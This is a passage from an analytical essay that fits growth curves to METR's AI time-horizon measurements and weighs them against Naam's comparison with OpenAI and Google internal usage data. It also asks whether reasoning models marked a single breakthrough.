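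That is hyperbolic growth with $r$ of about 1.15. The first ten doublings take 26 months, the first twenty take 35 months, and all the remaining doublings happen in the five months after that.

The curves below are least-squares fits to the logarithm of the time horizon. The final column extends each curve to early October 2026, by which time Epoch had tested GPT-6 Astra.

| Description | Best fit | Typical error | Forecast for October 2026 |
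|---|---|---|---|
| One steady rate | Doubles every 4.1 months | 1.7-fold | 32 hours |
| Two steady rates | Almost flat until March 2024, then doubles every 3 months | 1.2-fold | 81 hours |
| Each doubling 10% shorter | Doubling time reaches four months in September 2024, infinite in January 2028 | 1.5-fold | about 190 hours |

The model with a break fits the data most closely, as expected given its two extra parameters. Under the small-sample version of the Akaike criterion, its better fit is worth 16 points over the single rate, but the penalty for the extra parameters is 28 points, so it ranks below the single rate. The model with shrinking doubling times beats the single rate by about 4 points with no extra parameters, which is a mild preference. The flat stretch before the break also rests on two versions of GPT-4 and one close successor, so it is weak evidence about the field as a whole.

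A single doubling time of about four months fits the early models poorly. It predicts 15 minutes for GPT-4o, above the interval's upper limit of 10 minutes, and its prediction for the first GPT-4 is just below that model's lower limit. Anyone defending a single rate therefore has to explain why several models stayed near five minutes for over a year.

The old trend, a seven-month doubling time, is too slow to fit the data since 2023. Starting from GPT-4's time horizon of 3.5 minutes, it would reach only two and a half hours by February 2026. Starting from the top of GPT-4's interval, it would reach just under five hours, still below the lower bound for Opus 4.6.

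If GPT-6 Astra's time horizon is about 40 hours, the forecast that assumed shrinking doubling times overshot the most, by almost a factor of five. Whether that refutes the fitted curve depends on the error in the new estimate. The interval for Opus 4.6 ran from less than half the central estimate to more than five times it, and a proportionally wide interval around 40 hours would include all three forecasts.

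The average doubling time gives a more direct test. From GPT-4o to Opus 4.5, the time horizon doubled six times (64-fold) in a little over 18 months, or about once every 3.1 months. The rise from Opus 4.5 to a 40-hour time horizon in October 2026 is another 2.9 doublings, at about 3.6 months each. If each doubling had taken 10% less time than the last, the later ones would have been much shorter. They appear slightly longer, though the difference is well within the measurement error.

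Some accelerating curves are clearly wrong. If the doubling time had started at four months with GPT-4o and shrunk by 10% with each doubling, the time horizon would have reached about 360 hours, or nine working weeks, by October 2026. An earlier example is the curve in the scenario *AI 2027*, which used time horizons at 80% success. In August 2025, a forum comment in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reported that GPT-5's 80% time horizon was 25 minutes, and a reply pointed out that the scenario's curve reached four hours by the end of that year.

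The same kind of curve still fits if it starts later. If the doubling time starts at four months with Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and shrinks by 10% with each doubling, the curve reaches 39 hours in October 2026, almost exactly the reported level, and goes to infinity in March 2029. A constant four-month doubling time from the same start gives 32 hours in October 2026. By October 2027, the two curves would differ by a factor of nearly five, which even a noisy test could probably detect.

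### One breakthrough or many small gains

If a few large advances produce most progress, growth should come in bursts, and its future depends on when the next advance arrives. A smooth curve is a better guide to future growth if progress is the sum of many small improvements. The time horizon data include only one clear candidate for a large advance, the move to reasoning models. They can't show whether the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, was another, because even GPT-2, the earliest model in the series, was a transformer.

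The time horizon rose about 144-fold in the 21 months between GPT-4o and Opus 4.6. At the old rate of one doubling every 196 days, it would have risen about ninefold. By this rough calculation, the move to reasoning added at most the remaining factor of 15, since other improvements may also have sped up.

The label "reasoning" covers several changes. Epoch AI notes that within a few months, companies started to produce models that wrote out their reasoning, used much more reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and let models use more computing power on each answer. The records don't show how much each change contributed. A single invention adopted once should mainly raise the level of performance, so the steeper slope suggests that the new approach also led to a series of further improvements.

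Progress within that approach looked fairly gradual. ryan_greenblatt (2025) recalls in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* having seen reasonable arguments that much larger reinforcement learning runs could bring an eight-hour time horizon by August 2025. GPT-5 reached only about two hours on the tasks METR then used. The time horizon's doubling time had fallen from about 210 days historically to 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025, but the larger training runs had produced no very large jump.

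If dprkay is right that Anthropic's scores jumped, the company's Mythos models may have been a second large step. Even METR's slope of about 29 points a year on Anthropic's version of the ECI is based on only a handful of models. People also disagree about how much of the increase AI itself caused.

The evidence favours a mixture of one large change of direction in 2024 and many smaller gains along the new path. This pattern fits the stacked S-curve model, but it also fits Hanson's model, in which a new activity can raise the growth rate and keep it there. To tell the two models apart, researchers would need to see the gains from reasoning run out or continue for many more doublings. One or two breaks in seven years are also too few to estimate when the next will come.

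### Tasks that need judgement

The measures that accelerated may be a limited guide to intelligence as a whole because they test programming and mathematics. A computer can check most answers in these fields, so companies can use reinforcement learning to improve these skills directly. Epoch AI cautions that abilities that are harder to check may not have sped up as much.

METR's November update included some tasks of that kind. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying a report by MIT Technology Review, describes two. In one, AI systems had to design new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In the other, the systems had to score philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

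These results matter for the self-improvement loop because choosing a research direction also requires judgement, and it may take months to learn whether the choice was good. But they measure ability at only one date, so they don't show how fast it is growing. An AI that fails every task today could be improving quickly below the threshold for success, just as an early model with a time horizon of a few minutes would have failed every day-long task. METR would have to repeat the same judgement tasks on several generations of AI to measure any improvement.

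METR found similar exponential trends in other domains, although the time horizons differed greatly. It also found that AI systems performed substantially worse when people judged their work as a whole than when automatic checks scored it. If the time horizon on messy work were always a twentieth of the one on clean tasks, it would grow just as fast but lag by a little over four doublings, or about 16 months at the latest reported pace.

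Better measurement of research ability may also require more than a single score. METR (2026) judged Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 to be a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, based mainly on one demanding test, the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, and on information from Anthropic. METR also thought that Mythos 5.2 probably couldn't fully automate AI research, but was uncertain. Such judgements can be informative, but they don't provide a series of numbers for fitting a growth curve.

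### Naam's comparison with work inside companies

The writer Ramez Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that even the trend on checkable tasks is misleading about real work. He compares benchmark-based estimates, which convert ECI scores into METR-style time horizons, with data that OpenAI and Google have released about how their own staff use AI. For the same models at 80% success, the benchmark-based horizons are 33 times as long as the figure from OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as the figure from Google's.

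The gap is wider for the leading models as of September 2026. Naam's conversion gives them an 80% time horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate and 177 times Google's, implying internal estimates of about 12 minutes and 9 minutes. The gap is also widening, because according to Naam, OpenAI's internal time horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

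The comparison gives strong reason not to read a benchmark time horizon as the length of job a company can hand to AI. METR agrees with much of this. Its tasks come with clear instructions and need little knowledge of a particular workplace, and it expects time horizons on economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. Naam credits METR with understanding the problem and working to improve its tests.

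The best reply is that an 80% threshold is very sensitive to tasks that fail for reasons unrelated to their length. On METR's original tasks, GPT-5's time horizon was 137 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. If 15% of real requests are impossible, perhaps because the AI lacks permission to open a file, it must succeed on 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. That means odds of 16 to 1 instead of 4 to 1. On GPT-5's curve, this change alone cuts the 80% time horizon from 25 minutes to under 5. If 20% of requests are impossible, the AI can't reach 80% however short the tasks are.

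Naam lists objections that critics have raised, including that some tasks are impossible, that the ECI may be a poor basis for the conversion, and that Anthropic may be far ahead of the companies in his data. The conversion is a weakness because it extends a relationship between two benchmarks into a range where METR had few reliable readings. A lead by Anthropic could explain part of the gap for the best models, but not the 33-fold and 41-fold gaps, which compare estimates for the same models.

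None of these replies fully accounts for the slow growth. A constant share of impossible requests shortens every time horizon by the same factor, so it leaves the doubling time unchanged. Staff may hand over harder work as AI improves, which would hold down the success rate at each task length, but testing that explanation requires data on how the requests changed. The internal data cover only four months and two companies. If time horizons in that data keep growing much more slowly than in METR's tests for another year, on a fixed mix of work, the fast doubling in METR's tests will look specific to checkable tasks rather than true of AI ability in general.
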